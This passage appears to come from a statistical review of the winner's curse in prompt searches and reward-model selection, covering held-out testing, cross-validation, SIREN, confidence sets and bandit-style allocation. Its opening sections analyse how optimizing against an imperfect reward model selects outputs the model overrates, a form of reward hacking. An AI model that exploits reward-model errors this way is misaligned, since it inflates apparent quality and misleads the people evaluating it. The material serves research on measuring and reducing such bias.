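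Their construction makes extremely high rewards more likely, though still rare. Suppose the chance of a reward above x is 1/x³, so a reward above 1,000 has a chance of one in a billion. Raising that chance to one in a thousand adds about 1.5 to the average reward, or 1.7 standard deviations, with a KL divergence from the original model of 0.013 nats. If rewards were normally distributed, no method could gain more than 0.16 standard deviations at the same KL divergence. If the high rewards are errors, almost none of the 1.7 standard deviations is a real improvement.

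The theorem shows that such models exist but doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that training with a fixed penalty would more likely increase both the distance and the reward, which might still improve real quality.

Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in existing reward models. Scores from Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, were close to normal on 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. On random strings of tokens, the evidence was ambiguous. A direct search for high-scoring text found only modest rewards, on text that the chat model would almost never write. The error was unknown, so these tests measured the reward itself, and a sample of 16,000 contains little information about rarer events. The results still make heavy tails an unlikely explanation for the decline that Gao and colleagues observed, which Kwa and colleagues attribute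 instead to a dependence between error and quality.

### How much more data helps

Aouad and colleagues re-examined the effect of training data, for which the original experiment had found no simple law. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and sampled 8,192 outputs for each of 128 test prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward across the values of n they tried.

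This peak grew roughly like √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons, which rises by only 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A formula based on ln M did almost as well, at 99.0%, and did slightly better than √(ln M) when the smallest proxies were trained on noisy labels. The evidence is therefore much stronger for very slow growth with more data than for the exact formula.

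The winner's curse inflates the peaks, since each is the highest of several averages on the same 128 prompts. The effect should be small because neighbouring values of n share most of their outputs.

A simple model explains why data might help so slowly. M comparisons involve at most 2M different outputs. If a share p of all possible outputs is relevant to a given prompt, the comparisons contain information about roughly 2pM relevant outputs at most. Even someone who knew exactly how good each of these was could do no better than pick the best of them, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws grows like the square root of the logarithm. Combined with the limit set by distance, the largest possible gain is

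σ√(2·min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

Sampling more outputs stops helping once K exceeds the second term. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend increasing the distance in line with ln(pM). Since the distance is close to ln n − 1, this means increasing n roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. However, their proof that the gain is achievable only supports increasing n more slowly, with √M. Neither result can be used to choose n for a particular reward model, because p is unknown.

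This theory predicts a ceiling on the gold reward but no decline. The ideal proxy in the proof is the expected gold reward given all the comparisons. This is a posterior average of the kind Smith and Winkler recommend, so the gold reward of the outputs it selects does not, on average, fall below its predictions. A decline therefore shows that a trained reward model is worse than this ideal on the outputs that selection favors. Aouad and colleagues mention deliberately pessimistic scoring and combining several reward models as ways to reduce the damage, citing Audrey Huang and colleagues (2025) among others.

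### Errors that a fresh test cannot remove

Testing a winning prompt on new questions removes the part of its score that was due to luck, but rescoring an answer with the same reward model repeats the model's error. Similarly, a wrong program that passes a faulty test will pass it every time. If the scorer is partly random, averaging repeated scores removes only the random part of the error.

Testing on new prompts does not remove the selection bias, because best-of-n samples and selects again for each prompt and still favors outputs that the reward model overrates. The average proxy reward on held-out prompts will closely match the earlier average, but this agreement gives no information about the gold reward.

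Both kinds of error can occur in the same prompt search, for example when a model judges the answers and consistently overrates a certain style. In the earlier example with 200 items, the standard deviation was 2 points for the true differences between prompts and 3.24 points for the noise. Suppose the judge also has a persistent bias for or against each prompt, independent of the prompt's quality, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The normal model then gives the following average leads for the best of 1,000 prompts.

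| Measurement of the winner | Lead over the average prompt (points) |
|---|---|
| Selection score | 13.9 |
| Unlimited fresh items, same judge | 6.0 |
| True quality | 3.0 |

Retesting on fresh items with the same judge removes most of the inflation, but the measured lead is still twice the real one. Adding more items cannot close the remaining gap, and only a different measure of quality would reveal it.

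Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) show in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* how this problem makes sample splitting fail. They study decisions such as which city to send a refugee to, where nobody can observe what would have happened in the other cities. Researchers often fit a model to predict outcomes, choose the decisions with the best predictions, and use a model again to estimate the benefit. With sample splitting, they fit one model to choose the decisions and another, on separate data, to evaluate them. The estimate is still off by the evaluation model's average error on the chosen decisions, which may not be zero.

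In the simplest example, the outcome depends on a single dose between 0 and 1. It rises in a straight line until the dose reaches 0.99, then drops to zero at a dose of 1. A straight line through the origin fits these data closely, with a typical error of about 6% of the highest outcome. The line predicts that the full dose is best and gives 99.5% of the highest possible outcome, but the real outcome is zero. Fitting a second line to separate data gives the same line and the same wrong prediction, even with unlimited data.

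Bastani and colleagues got similar results in a simulation of refugee placement. No method could beat random assignment in the simulation, yet the usual evaluation reported gains of about 60%. They also examined 55 *Management Science* articles that used a fitted model to choose decisions and reported the improvement, and 53 relied on model predictions to evaluate it. Neither finding shows that the reported gains are false. Published studies of refugee placement had estimated gains of 22 to 75%, and one of the research groups later developed estimates that avoid the problem.

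Such estimates use real outcomes. If past decisions were assigned at random with known probabilities, researchers can take the people who happened to receive the decision the new method would have made and weight their outcomes using those probabilities. On separate data, this estimate is unbiased even if the predictive model is poor, but it can be very noisy.

Sample splitting does work when each option on a fixed list is applied to everyone and its average outcome is measured directly. A prompt search with reliably marked answers meets these conditions. A search that relies on a learned judge is closer to the refugee example, because its held-out score is still a prediction of what people would think.

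### How well a judge picks among answers to one question

A judge can agree fairly well with reference scores overall and still be poor at choosing the best answer to a prompt. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested GPT-5 as a judge on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Each prompt had four answers from Llama models, with a reference score for each answer serving as the gold reward. Across all answers, the judge's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores. But choosing the answer with the highest judge score captured only 21% of the gain that a perfect choice would have achieved over a random one.

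The judge and the reference agreed mostly on which prompts had low-scoring answers overall. For some prompts, both gave low scores to all four answers, which raises the overall correlation but doesn't help choose between those answers. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27.

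In the normal selection model, the share of the possible gain that selection captures equals the correlation between score and quality among the options being compared, which is the square root of the reliability. With a correlation of 0.27, selection would capture 27% of the gain, close to the 21% Landesberg measured. Using the overall correlation instead would have predicted 47%.

Ties were part of the problem. The judge could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and two answers to the same prompt tied about two thirds of the time. In a separate test on 7,000 pairs of answers, asking the judge which answer was better cut ties from 60% to 4% and raised the captured gain from 21% to 61%. That test included 500 easy pairs, which inflated the result, and direct comparison did not always help as much when choosing among four answers.

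A prompt search that uses the same judge would probably choose better than best-of-n does here, because it averages each candidate's scores over many items. But averaging does not reduce an error that shifts most of a candidate's scores in the same direction, such as extra credit for a confident tone, and a search over many prompts has many chances to select one because of that error.

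## How to report a winner's score without the bias

A reader of a search result may want to know how good the winning prompt is, or how good a prompt the same search would return on average if repeated. These questions can have different answers, and answering them requires different data.

In the opening example, prompt B won, and its true accuracy is 63%. If someone repeated the contest on many fresh sets of 100 questions, and the prompts' errors were independent, A (true accuracy 66%) would win 53% of the time, B 24%, C (61%) 13% and the starting prompt (60%) 10%. The winning prompt's true accuracy would average 64%.

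Anyone who plans to use prompt B needs the first figure, while anyone who wants to compare two optimizers or run one on a new task needs the second. Testing B further cannot provide the second figure, because the quality of the returned prompt varies between optimizer runs, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The distinction matters even when scores are exact, as the gap between EvoX's best and average runs on the Cloudcast task showed.

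Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, define the average quality for a given search budget as

θ = E[μ(W, â(D))].

Here D is the set of items that guides the search, â(D) is the prompt the search returns, W is a fresh item, and μ is that prompt's expected score on the item. The average is over different sets D, the search's randomness and fresh items. The quality of one particular winner is its average score over fresh items alone, with the prompt held fixed.

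### Scoring the winner once on a held-out set

The simplest way to measure a winner's quality is to score it once on items that nobody has used to generate, choose or revise candidates. Luck on these items played no part in the selection, so the score is unbiased. It still has sampling error, which the next table gives for a prompt with 70% accuracy.

| Held-out items | Standard error (points) | 95% interval (points) |
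|---|---|---|
| 64 | 5.7 | ±11.2 |
| 200 | 3.2 | ±6.4 |
| 500 | 2.0 | ±4.0 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | ±2.8 |
| 2,000 | 1.0 | ±2.0 |
| 8,000 | 0.5 | ±1.0 |

Testing the winner on new items takes little extra computation, because only the winner has to run on them. Scoring 1,000 prompts on 200 items each takes 200,000 runs, and testing the winner on 2,000 new items adds 1%.

The main drawback of holding out items is that they cannot help with the selection. Suppose only 400 items exist, and the 1,000 prompts differ in true accuracy with a standard deviation of 2 points, as in the earlier examples. Choosing on all 400 gives a winner whose true accuracy is 4.3 points above the average prompt's. Choosing on 200 and testing on the other 200 gives one that is 3.4 points above. Getting an unbiased score this way therefore means accepting a winner that is about a point less accurate, and the score still has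 a standard error of 3.2 points.

The winner's gain over the starting prompt should be measured on held-out items that both prompts answer. If the per-item difference has a variance of 0.1, within the range that Hu and Tang measured for rewrites, an interval of ±2 points takes about 1,000 items. If the two prompts each had 70% accuracy and their results were uncorrelated, it would take about 4,000.

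### Several finalists on one held-out set

The winner's curse returns if someone tests several finalists on the held-out set and reports the best score. The next table shows how much that score is inflated on average when the finalists are equally good and the set has 200 items.

| Finalists | Inflation, independent errors (points) | Inflation, correlation of 0.8 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
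| 5 | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 2.2 |

A conventional confidence interval does not remove the bias. In a simulation with 500 items, Zhang and colleagues put a 95% interval around the top score among equally good candidates. With one candidate, the interval contained the true value 95.7% of the time. With 50 candidates, it did so only 49.3% of the time, and every interval that missed lay above the true value. The intervals were wide enough for the variation in the top score, but their centres were 4.3 points too high on average.

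One solution is to choose among the finalists on a third set of items, as *AIRA2* did, and score only the chosen one on the held-out set. The other is to report all the finalists with a Bonferroni correction. For five finalists on 200 items, the correction widens each interval from ±6.4 to ±8.3 points, and the intervals are then valid for whichever finalist someone picks.

### Nested cross-validation

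When items are scarce, cross-validation can use all of them for both selection and testing. It splits the data into parts called folds, builds a model on all but one, tests it on the remaining fold, and repeats until every fold has been used for testing.

Cross-validation gives a biased error estimate if it is also used to choose the model. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, demonstrated this on simulated gene data. Each dataset had 40 samples in two classes, with 6,000 measurements per sample. The measurements were all noise, so every classifier had a true error rate of 50%. They tried many settings of a classifier on each dataset and kept the one with the lowest cross-validated error. That error averaged 37.8%, and in 18.5% of the datasets it was below 30%.

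Nested cross-validation fixes this by putting the whole selection process inside another cross-validation. With five folds, a prompt search would proceed as follows:

1. Divide the items into five folds and set one aside.
2. Run the complete search on the other four, including writing the prompts, scoring them and choosing a winner.
3. Score that winner on the fold set aside.
4. Repeat with each of the other folds set aside, and average the five scores.

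Nested cross-validation tests each prompt only on items that the search for that prompt never used. Varma and Simon set aside one sample at a time and repeated the tuning on the other 39. On the noise data, their nested estimate was 54.2%, much closer to the true 50%.

Varma and Simon attributed the remaining difference to training on 39 samples instead of 40. That cannot explain a difference on pure noise, where the error rate is 50% however many samples are used for training. A more likely cause is that setting aside one sample leaves its class with 19 examples against 20 for the other, which can tilt the prediction towards the wrong class. When they added real differences between the classes, the nested estimate for another type of classifier was 35.3% and the true error was 32.0%. The smaller training set could explain some of that gap.

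Every step that uses the data has to be inside the outer loop. If someone first tunes the starting prompt on all the items, or shows failures from the held-out fold to the proposer, the final average is biased again.

Nested cross-validation evaluates the search procedure rather than a single prompt, because the five searches may return five different prompts. *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data* likewise attributes a classifier's cross-validated error to the algorithm that builds the model, not to one specific model. *Estimating misclassification error* advises against using cross-validation to estimate the error of an existing classifier. In the prompt example, the average score is for searches that each use 80% of the items. The operator would normally run the search once more on all the items and use that winner, which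 has no separate test score.

The method also takes a lot of computation, since five folds require five complete searches plus the final one. It is older than its current name. According to *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models*, the statistician Stone had described the same procedure earlier, and Varma and Simon's contribution was to show how large the bias can be without it.

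### Cross-fitting

Cross-fitting is a cheaper version that repeats only the choice. The operator takes a fixed list of candidates and scores them all on a set of items that played no part in writing them. The calculation then has three steps:

1. Divide the items into two halves, choose the top candidate on the first half, and record its score on the second.
2. Choose the top candidate on the second half, and record its score on the first.
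3. Average the two recorded scores.

Cross-fitting needs no further model runs if the log contains every candidate's result on every item. With two folds, each score is unbiased for the candidate chosen in that step, but that candidate was chosen on only half the items, so the average of the scores tends to underestimate the final winner, which is chosen on all of them. In the example with 1,000 prompts and 200 items, the prompt chosen on all 200 is truly 3.4 points better than the average prompt, while one chosen on 100 is only 2.6 points better, so cross-fitting would underestimate the winner by 0.8 points on average. With ten folds, each choice uses 180 items and the underestimate shrinks to about 0.1 points.

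### SIREN

Zhang and colleagues developed a more elaborate form of cross-fitting called SIREN (Selection-aware Inference for Repeated-split EvaluatioN). It starts after the search has finished:

1. Freeze a shortlist of the candidates that the search retained.
2. Take a separate pool of items and split it at random into two halves.
3. Score the shortlist on the first half, and convert the scores into weights that add up to one.
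4. Use these weights to average the candidates' scores on the second half.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with new splits, ten in the main experiments, and average the results.

The softmax function makes each candidate's weight proportional to exp(score/τ). A small τ puts almost all the weight on the top scorer, and raising τ spreads it more evenly. The weighted average of the scores is the expected score of a "soft" rule that picks one candidate at random, using the weights as probabilities.

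τ strongly affects what SIREN measures. The main experiments used τ = 1 with scores between 0 and 1, so a prompt with 40% accuracy gets only about 1.1 times the weight of one with 30%. In a shortlist with one prompt at 40% and nine at 30%, the best prompt gets a weight of 10.9%, compared with 10% if all weights were equal. With this setting, SIREN's score is very close to the plain average of the shortlist.

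#### The multiplier bootstrap and the theorems

SIREN also gives a confidence interval. Each item can affect the estimate in two ways, through the test scores when it is in the second half of a split and through the weights when it is in the first. SIREN adds up both effects over all splits to get one contribution ψ_i for item i. It then draws an independent standard normal number ζ_i for each of the M items and computes

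(1/√M) · Σ ζ_i(ψ_i − average ψ).

Repeating this 2,000 times approximates the distribution of √M times the estimate's error. This method, called a multiplier bootstrap, does not rerun the search or the model. Using the same ζ_i for every model and search budget preserves the correlations between their scores, so SIREN can also produce intervals that hold for all models and budgets at once.

Two theorems support the method. The error of the estimate approaches a normal distribution as the item pool grows, and the bootstrap reproduces the distribution of that error. Both theorems assume that the items are drawn independently from one distribution, that the splits are random and made without regard to the results, and that the numbers of models, budgets, splits and shortlisted candidates are fixed. They also take the completed search and its shortlist as given.

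The weights must also change smoothly with the scores. Always picking the top scorer fails here, because a tiny change in scores can move all the weight from one candidate to another. In a simulation with two nearly equal candidates, 95% intervals for the top-scorer rule contained their target as little as 89.8% of the time. Intervals for softmax weights with τ = 0.1 contained their target between 93.7% and 96.0% of the time.

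#### The MMLU-Pro experiments

Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on the maths and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Two optimizers, random search and DSPy's MIPROv2, searched for prompts for eleven open-weight models at four budgets, from 500,000 to 6.5 million tokens. There were 176 combinations of subject, optimizer, model and budget. Each search used 100 items and kept ten candidates for random search or six for MIPROv2. They used a separate pool of more than 1,000 items for reporting.

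The main results compare each method with the value of the soft rule on the observed scores. The top score on the whole pool was higher than this reference by 3.06 points for random search and 1.43 for DSPy on maths, and by 1.90 for random search and 1.01 for DSPy on law. SIREN's average differences from this reference were between −0.20 and +0.08 points.

Only part of these differences is inflation, because the soft rule and the winner are different targets. An appendix therefore compares each method with its own target.

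| Method | Average distance from the soft rule (points) | Average error against its own target (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Top score on the whole pool | 1.85 | 0.22 |
| Choose on one half, score on the other | 1.67 | 1.28 |
| The same, averaged over ten splits | 1.30 | 0.56 |
| SIREN | 0.24 | 0.24 |

By the second measure, the naive top score did as well as SIREN. But this comparison simulates new data as if the observed scores were the true scores, so it cannot detect luck already in those scores.

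The repeated splits give a better estimate of the inflation. When winners were chosen on one half of the pool and scored on the other, their scores averaged 0.8 points below the top score on the whole pool. Some of that gap arises because choosing on half the items gives worse winners, so the average inflation was probably no more than about 0.8 points. At least a point of the 1.85-point difference from the soft rule therefore arose because the winners were better than the mix of shortlisted prompts.

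The targets can be far apart. On maths with random search and the smallest budget, the best prompt for Qwen2.5-7B scored 32.4%, and the average over repeated splits was 32.3%, so its score was hardly inflated. The default prompt scored 32.5%. SIREN's figure was 21.3%, which suggests that the search had done great harm, but the prompt an operator would deploy was about as good as the default.

SIREN's target also differs from the average quality θ, because SIREN examines one finished search. Zhang and colleagues ran a search for law prompts ten times, using five sets of development items with two random seeds each. They picked one of the ten runs in advance and compared its soft rule with the prompts that all ten runs returned. On separate items, the soft rule scored 0.47 points lower than the average returned prompt. The 95% interval for this difference, −2.98 to +1.89 points, is too wide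 to show that the two targets are nearly equal.

SIREN with τ = 1 is therefore suitable for someone who will pick from the shortlist almost at random. For a prompt that will be deployed, it is simpler to choose the winner on the search items and score it once on the separate pool.

### Intervals that need no new data

*Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2024) develops confidence intervals and estimates that correct for selection using the original data, so they can be used when no fresh items are available. Unlike shrinkage, these methods do not need a prior for the candidates' quality.

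A conditional interval has its stated coverage among repetitions of the contest that the same candidate wins. The winner's score must be higher than the runner-up's, so if the errors are independent and normal, its distribution is a normal curve cut off below the runner-up's score. The interval contains every value of the winner's true quality for which the observed score would be neither surprisingly high nor low on that curve.

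The next table shows this calculation for a winner with a selection score of 78% and noise of 3.24 points. The corrected estimate is median-unbiased, so it is too high as often as it is too low. An ordinary 95% interval would run from 72% to 84%.

| Lead over the runner-up (points) | Corrected estimate (%) | Conditional 95% interval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 78.0 | 71 to 84 |
| 6 | 77.9 | 70 to 84 |
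| 3 | 76.8 | 64 to 84 |
| 1 | 71.5 | 39 to 83 |

A conditional interval corrects the score only slightly when the winner has a large lead, because that candidate would probably have won even with less luck. When the lead is small, a much worse candidate that happened to win would probably also have scored just above the runner-up, so the observed score does little to rule out a very low true quality. If the winner leads by one question out of 200, the interval's lower limit falls almost to zero. Close finishes are common when a search produces many variations on one prompt, so conditional intervals are often least useful when the winner's score is most inflated.

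Andrews and colleagues also offer hybrid intervals, which combine conditional intervals with projection intervals. A projection interval is wide enough to be valid for all the candidates at once, and so for whichever one wins. Hybrid intervals guarantee coverage only on average over the possible winners, but they avoid the extreme widths. With ten candidates, the lower end of a 99.5% projection interval would be about 67% in this example, so a hybrid that stays within it could not fall to 39%, even with a lead of only one point.

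*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates the inflation by resampling. The method repeatedly draws a smaller set of test items from the original set, finds the top scorer on each draw, and records how far its score on that draw exceeds its score on the full set. The correction is the average excess, scaled down to match the noise of the full set. The draws are smaller because the small gaps between close competitors are partly luck, and the added noise gives those gaps less effect on which competitor wins.

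Xu and colleagues applied the method to 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks. It lowered the score of the two tied leaders from 79.2% to 78.3%. The top score had risen 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than this correction. As a check, they split the tasks of 14 benchmarks in half, ranked the entries on one half and rescored them on the other. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 to 0.73 points.

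A search log with every candidate's result on every item would allow the same calculation. But this method and the intervals of Andrews and colleagues both assume a fixed list of candidates. If a loop used the items to write later candidates, the corrections miss any inflation in those candidates' scores that comes from building on earlier candidates that scored well by luck, or from containing answers to the items.

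### Confidence sets for the best candidate

A corrected score does not show whether the winner is the best candidate. A confidence set lists every candidate that could plausibly be the best, with a 95% chance that the best one is on the list.

*The Leaderboard Lottery* found that the reported winner was truly best only 0 to 58% of the time. It uses Multiple Comparisons with the Best to build a set of candidates meant to contain the best one. The method compares every pair of candidates on the same items and removes a candidate only if another beats it by more than a set margin, which is calculated by resampling the items and is large enough to allow for all the comparisons at once. In tests on six leaderboard tasks, the sets contained the best model at least 95% of the time, but they were large, with 8 to 35 models.

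The margin can be large in a prompt search too. For ten prompts with 70% accuracy on 200 questions, and a correlation of 0.8 between their errors, it would be about 5 points, so every prompt that close to the top score would stay in the set. With 1,000 questions, the margin would be about 2 points.

A more refined correction, used in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024), gives less weight to candidates that are clearly behind. In all but one problem, it produced smaller sets than a standard correction for all candidates. It also identified a single best model on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between pairs of answers.

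An ordinary 95% confidence set is valid only at one point chosen in advance. Checking it after every batch of items and stopping when the result looks convincing raises the chance of a false conclusion. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) constructs rankings that stay valid however often someone checks them. On a leaderboard of 395 models, its method produced no false findings that one model was better than another in 300 runs, with about 100 checks in each. A simpler method with only six checks also produced none.

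These sets are useful even when they are large. If the starting prompt is in the set, the results do not show that the search found anything better. If several prompts remain, the operator can choose the shortest or cheapest, as there is no strong evidence that it is worse. Testing on more items can show whether the remaining prompts are nearly equal or the original test was too small to separate them.

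### What a report should state

A reader needs enough information to judge how much luck the search could have collected and how accurate the final test was:

- **Candidates:** how many the search scored, including those from earlier rounds and from runs that the authors did not publish.
- **Selection items:** how many there were, and how many times each candidate ran on each item.
- **Reuse:** how many rounds used the same items, and whether the proposer saw only their scores or also the questions and answers.
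- **Held-out result:** the scores of the winner and the starting prompt on the same fresh items, the difference between them, and the standard errors.
- **Use of the held-out set:** how many candidates anyone tested on it, and whether the results influenced the choice.

The number of candidates matters especially when a report compares two methods. In another simulation by Zhang and colleagues, two systems had equally good candidates, but one chose among 50 and the other among three. When both were scored on the same 500 items, the system with 50 candidates had the higher top score 94% of the time.

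A report that makes a claim about an optimizer should also give the average held-out score over several complete searches and show how much the scores vary between searches. Testing one winner on more items makes its score more precise but doesn't measure that variation.

A short statement can cover most of this, for example: "We scored 1,000 prompts on the same 200 questions in one search, and the winner's selection score was 82%. We then tested only the winner and the starting prompt on 2,000 unused questions. The winner scored 73.0% (standard error 1.0) and the starting prompt 71.5% (1.0), a gain of 1.5 points (0.7)."

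## Search rules that choose better under noise

A fresh test corrects the winner's reported score but doesn't change which candidate the search picked. To pick a better candidate with the same number of evaluations, the search has to divide them differently among the candidates or change its rule for accepting a candidate.

### Many candidates or many items

With 20,000 evaluations, a search could score 1,000 prompts on 20 questions each or 10 prompts on 2,000 each. In the normal model, the winner's real lead over the average prompt is the best prompt's lead, e_N·s, times the square root of the reliability. The table uses the earlier example, with s = 2 points, 70% accuracy and independent noise.

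| Prompts | Items each | Noise σ | Best prompt's lead | Share captured | Winner's real lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 10.2 | 6.5 | 19% | 1.2 |
| 100 | 200 | 3.2 | 5.0 | 53% | 2.6 |
| 50 | 400 | 2.3 | 4.5 | 66% | 3.0 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 1.4 | 3.7 | 81% | 3.0 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 89% | 2.7 |

The real lead peaks at about 3.1 points with roughly 30 prompts. Below that number the scores are already reliable, so extra prompts cost little accuracy and raise the quality of the best one available. Far above it, noise dominates the scores. Ten times as many prompts then cut the captured share by nearly a factor of three, while the best prompt's lead grows by less than a third. (With only 20 questions per prompt, the normal formula is slightly generous. An exact calculation gives a lead of just over 1.0 instead of 1.2.)

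The peak is flat, and anything from 20 to 50 prompts comes within about 0.1 points of it. Its position depends on how much the prompts differ, moving from about 13 prompts at s = 1 to about 70 at s = 4. This fits the budget experiments in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection*, where more prompts kept helping only on the task with room for improvement.

### Dropping weak candidates early

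An equal split gives as many evaluations to hopeless prompts as to promising ones. Suppose the search instead scores 100 prompts on 100 questions each, then re-tests the top ten on 1,000 new questions each. This also takes 20,000 evaluations, but the winner's real lead rises to about 3.6 points, which no equal split can match.

Successive halving repeats this step until one prompt remains:

1. Divide the budget into equal rounds, one for each halving needed. Thirty prompts need five rounds, so a budget of 150 evaluations allows 30 per round.
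2. In each round, share the evaluations equally among the remaining prompts.
3. Drop the half with the lower averages and start the next round.

In this example, all 30 prompts are tested on one question in the first round. The 15 that remain are tested on two more, then eight on three more, four on seven more and the last two on 15 more. Each finalist is tested on 28 questions in total, compared with five under uniform scoring. The weakness is the first round, which eliminates half of the prompts based on a single answer each.

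*Efficient Prompt Optimization Through the Lens of Best Arm Identification* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) treats prompt selection as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which each option is like a slot machine with an unknown average payout. Many bandit algorithms try to maximize the total payout while they learn. Best-arm identification aims only to find the best machine by the end, which is closer to the goal of a prompt search. The paper's framework, TRIPLE, includes successive halving and continuous rejection, a more flexible method that can drop a prompt after any evaluation.

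With 30 prompts and 150 evaluations, the prompts chosen by the two methods had 12 to 16% higher test accuracy, in relative terms, than those chosen by uniform scoring. The two methods also beat UCB, a standard bandit algorithm that tries to maximize total reward during the search, by 3 to 7%. When Shi and colleagues added continuous rejection to APE, average accuracy over twelve tasks rose from 59% to 66%. A variant that also predicts each prompt's score from a numerical representation of its text reached 72%.

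These gains come from very small budgets and shrank as the budget grew. At 30 evaluations per prompt, all the methods did about equally well. Shi and colleagues explain that every method could by then identify the best prompt. A score on 30 questions has a standard error of about 8 points at 70% accuracy, so that explanation requires large differences between prompts. Shi and colleagues had also chosen their twelve tasks from 47, excluding those where all prompts did very well or very badly. A pool of similar rewrites would need far more evaluations before uniform scoring did as well as the other methods.

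### Hyperband

Successive halving requires choosing how many prompts to start with, which raises the budget question again. Hyperband avoids this choice by running successive halving several times with different starting numbers of prompts. *Hyperband-based Bayesian Optimization for Black-box Prompt Selection* (Schneider, Wistuba and colleagues, 2025) gives this schedule for a validation set of 80 items.

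| Version | On 10 items | On 20 items | On 40 items | On 80 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 prompts | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | | 6 prompts | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | | | 4 prompts | 2 |
| 4 | | | | 4 prompts |

Their full method, HbBoPs, also uses a statistical model of the earlier scores to choose which prompts enter each version. They tested it on ten tasks with three language models, choosing among 250 prompts with a budget large enough to score 25 of them on every validation item. The table gives the average test error, scaled so that 0 is the best of the 250 prompts and 1 is the worst.

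| Method | Test error |
|---|---|
| Score 25 random prompts on every item | 0.214 |
| Best method that uses every item for each prompt | 0.185 |
| TRIPLE, successive halving | 0.159 |
| HbBoPs | 0.150 |

Dropping weak prompts early clearly helped, but HbBoPs was not significantly better than successive halving at the full budget. Its advantage was larger at a quarter of the budget, where its error was about 24% lower.

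HbBoPs reached an error of 0.029 on the validation set, so it nearly always found a prompt close to the best there. No allocation rule could remove most of the much higher test error, because the prompt with the best validation score is often not the best on other questions. The test figure also somewhat overstates the error, because eight of the ten tasks had only 100 test questions, and the "best" prompt that defines zero error therefore scored well partly by luck.

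Standard Hyperband returns the candidate with the lowest recorded error, regardless of how many items it was scored on. Schneider and colleagues found that when the candidates were prompts, one with a lucky score on ten items could remain ranked first permanently, and the search soon stopped improving. They fixed this by comparing only prompts scored on the largest set of items used so far.

Keeping a prompt's earlier answers when it moved up a round also helped substantially. This roughly halves the number of model calls, but luck in the earlier rounds then still affects the prompt's later scores.

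### The survivor's remaining bias

A candidate that survives several cuts still has an inflated score, because each cut is a selection. In the example with 100 prompts and ten finalists, the winner's first-round score is about 5 points too high on average. If the search picks the winner by its average over all 1,100 questions, that average is 1.7 points too high. If it uses only the 1,000 new questions, the average over those is 1.4 points too high.

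This is much less than the 6.9 points for 100 prompts each scored on 200 questions, because the finalists' scores are more accurate. Removing the rest requires another set of items not used in any round.

Using only the new questions also barely reduces the quality of the choice here, since they outnumber the old ones ten to one. If all ten finalists got through on luck, their earlier scores no longer give any of them an advantage.

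Testing candidates on new problems is usually a better use of evaluations than repeating runs on old ones. McAndrews found that single runs overstated his pipelines' performance and recommended averaging three to five runs of each candidate during the search. But five runs on each of 25 problems take 125 evaluations, the same number as one run on each of 125 problems, and the larger set reduces the noise from the choice of problems as well as the noise between runs. Repeated runs make sense when there are no new problems left to use.

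McAndrews also suggested removing the randomness from the models' answers during the search. The one search that did so produced the weakest of his three winners. It solved 89.8 problems on average, compared with 93.8 and 98.2 for the other two. This result is weak evidence either way, because it comes from a single search and he tested the winner with the randomness switched back on.

### Scoring parent and child on the same items

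When a loop compares a new prompt with the incumbent, it should run both on the same items. For each item, the difference is +1 if the new prompt fixes a wrong answer, −1 if it breaks a right one and 0 otherwise. If q is the share of items on which exactly one prompt is right, and Δ is the true gain, then

variance of the measured gain = (q − Δ²)/m.

The average squared difference is q, since every changed answer contributes 1, and subtracting the squared average gives the variance.

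Suppose a rewrite fixes 8% of answers and breaks 5%, raising accuracy from 70% to 73%. Then q, the share of questions on which exactly one version is correct, is 0.13, and the measured gain on 200 shared questions has a standard error of 2.5 points. If each version were tested on a separate set of 200 questions, the standard error would be 4.5 points, and each set would need about three times as many questions to match the precision of the paired comparison.

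Schneider and colleagues found a smaller benefit inside Hyperband, where giving all prompts in a round the same items did slightly better than giving each its own sample, but not significantly. One likely reason is that they always chose the final prompt using the whole validation set, so the most important comparison was paired in both versions.

### Rules for accepting a change

The simplest acceptance rule keeps any change with a positive measured gain. A stricter rule requires the measured gain to reach a fixed threshold. In the example above, a one-sided test at the 5% level accepts only measured gains of at least 4.2 points. The rewrite that truly gains 3 points would pass this test 32% of the time, compared with 88% under the simplest rule. A rewrite that truly loses 3 points would pass 0.2% of the time, compared with 12%.

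McNemar's test uses only the changed answers. If a rewrite makes no difference to accuracy, each changed answer is equally likely to be a fix or a break. The test calculates how often a fair coin, tossed once per changed answer, would give at least as many heads as there were fixes. With 26 changed answers out of 200, a rewrite needs at least 18 fixes, and so at most 8 breaks, to pass at the 5% level. That is a measured gain of at least 5 points.

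Both tests need a number of items fixed in advance. ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, proposes a rule that can check the evidence after every item and stop as soon as it is conclusive. It treats the comparison as a series of bets:

1. Start with a wealth of 1.
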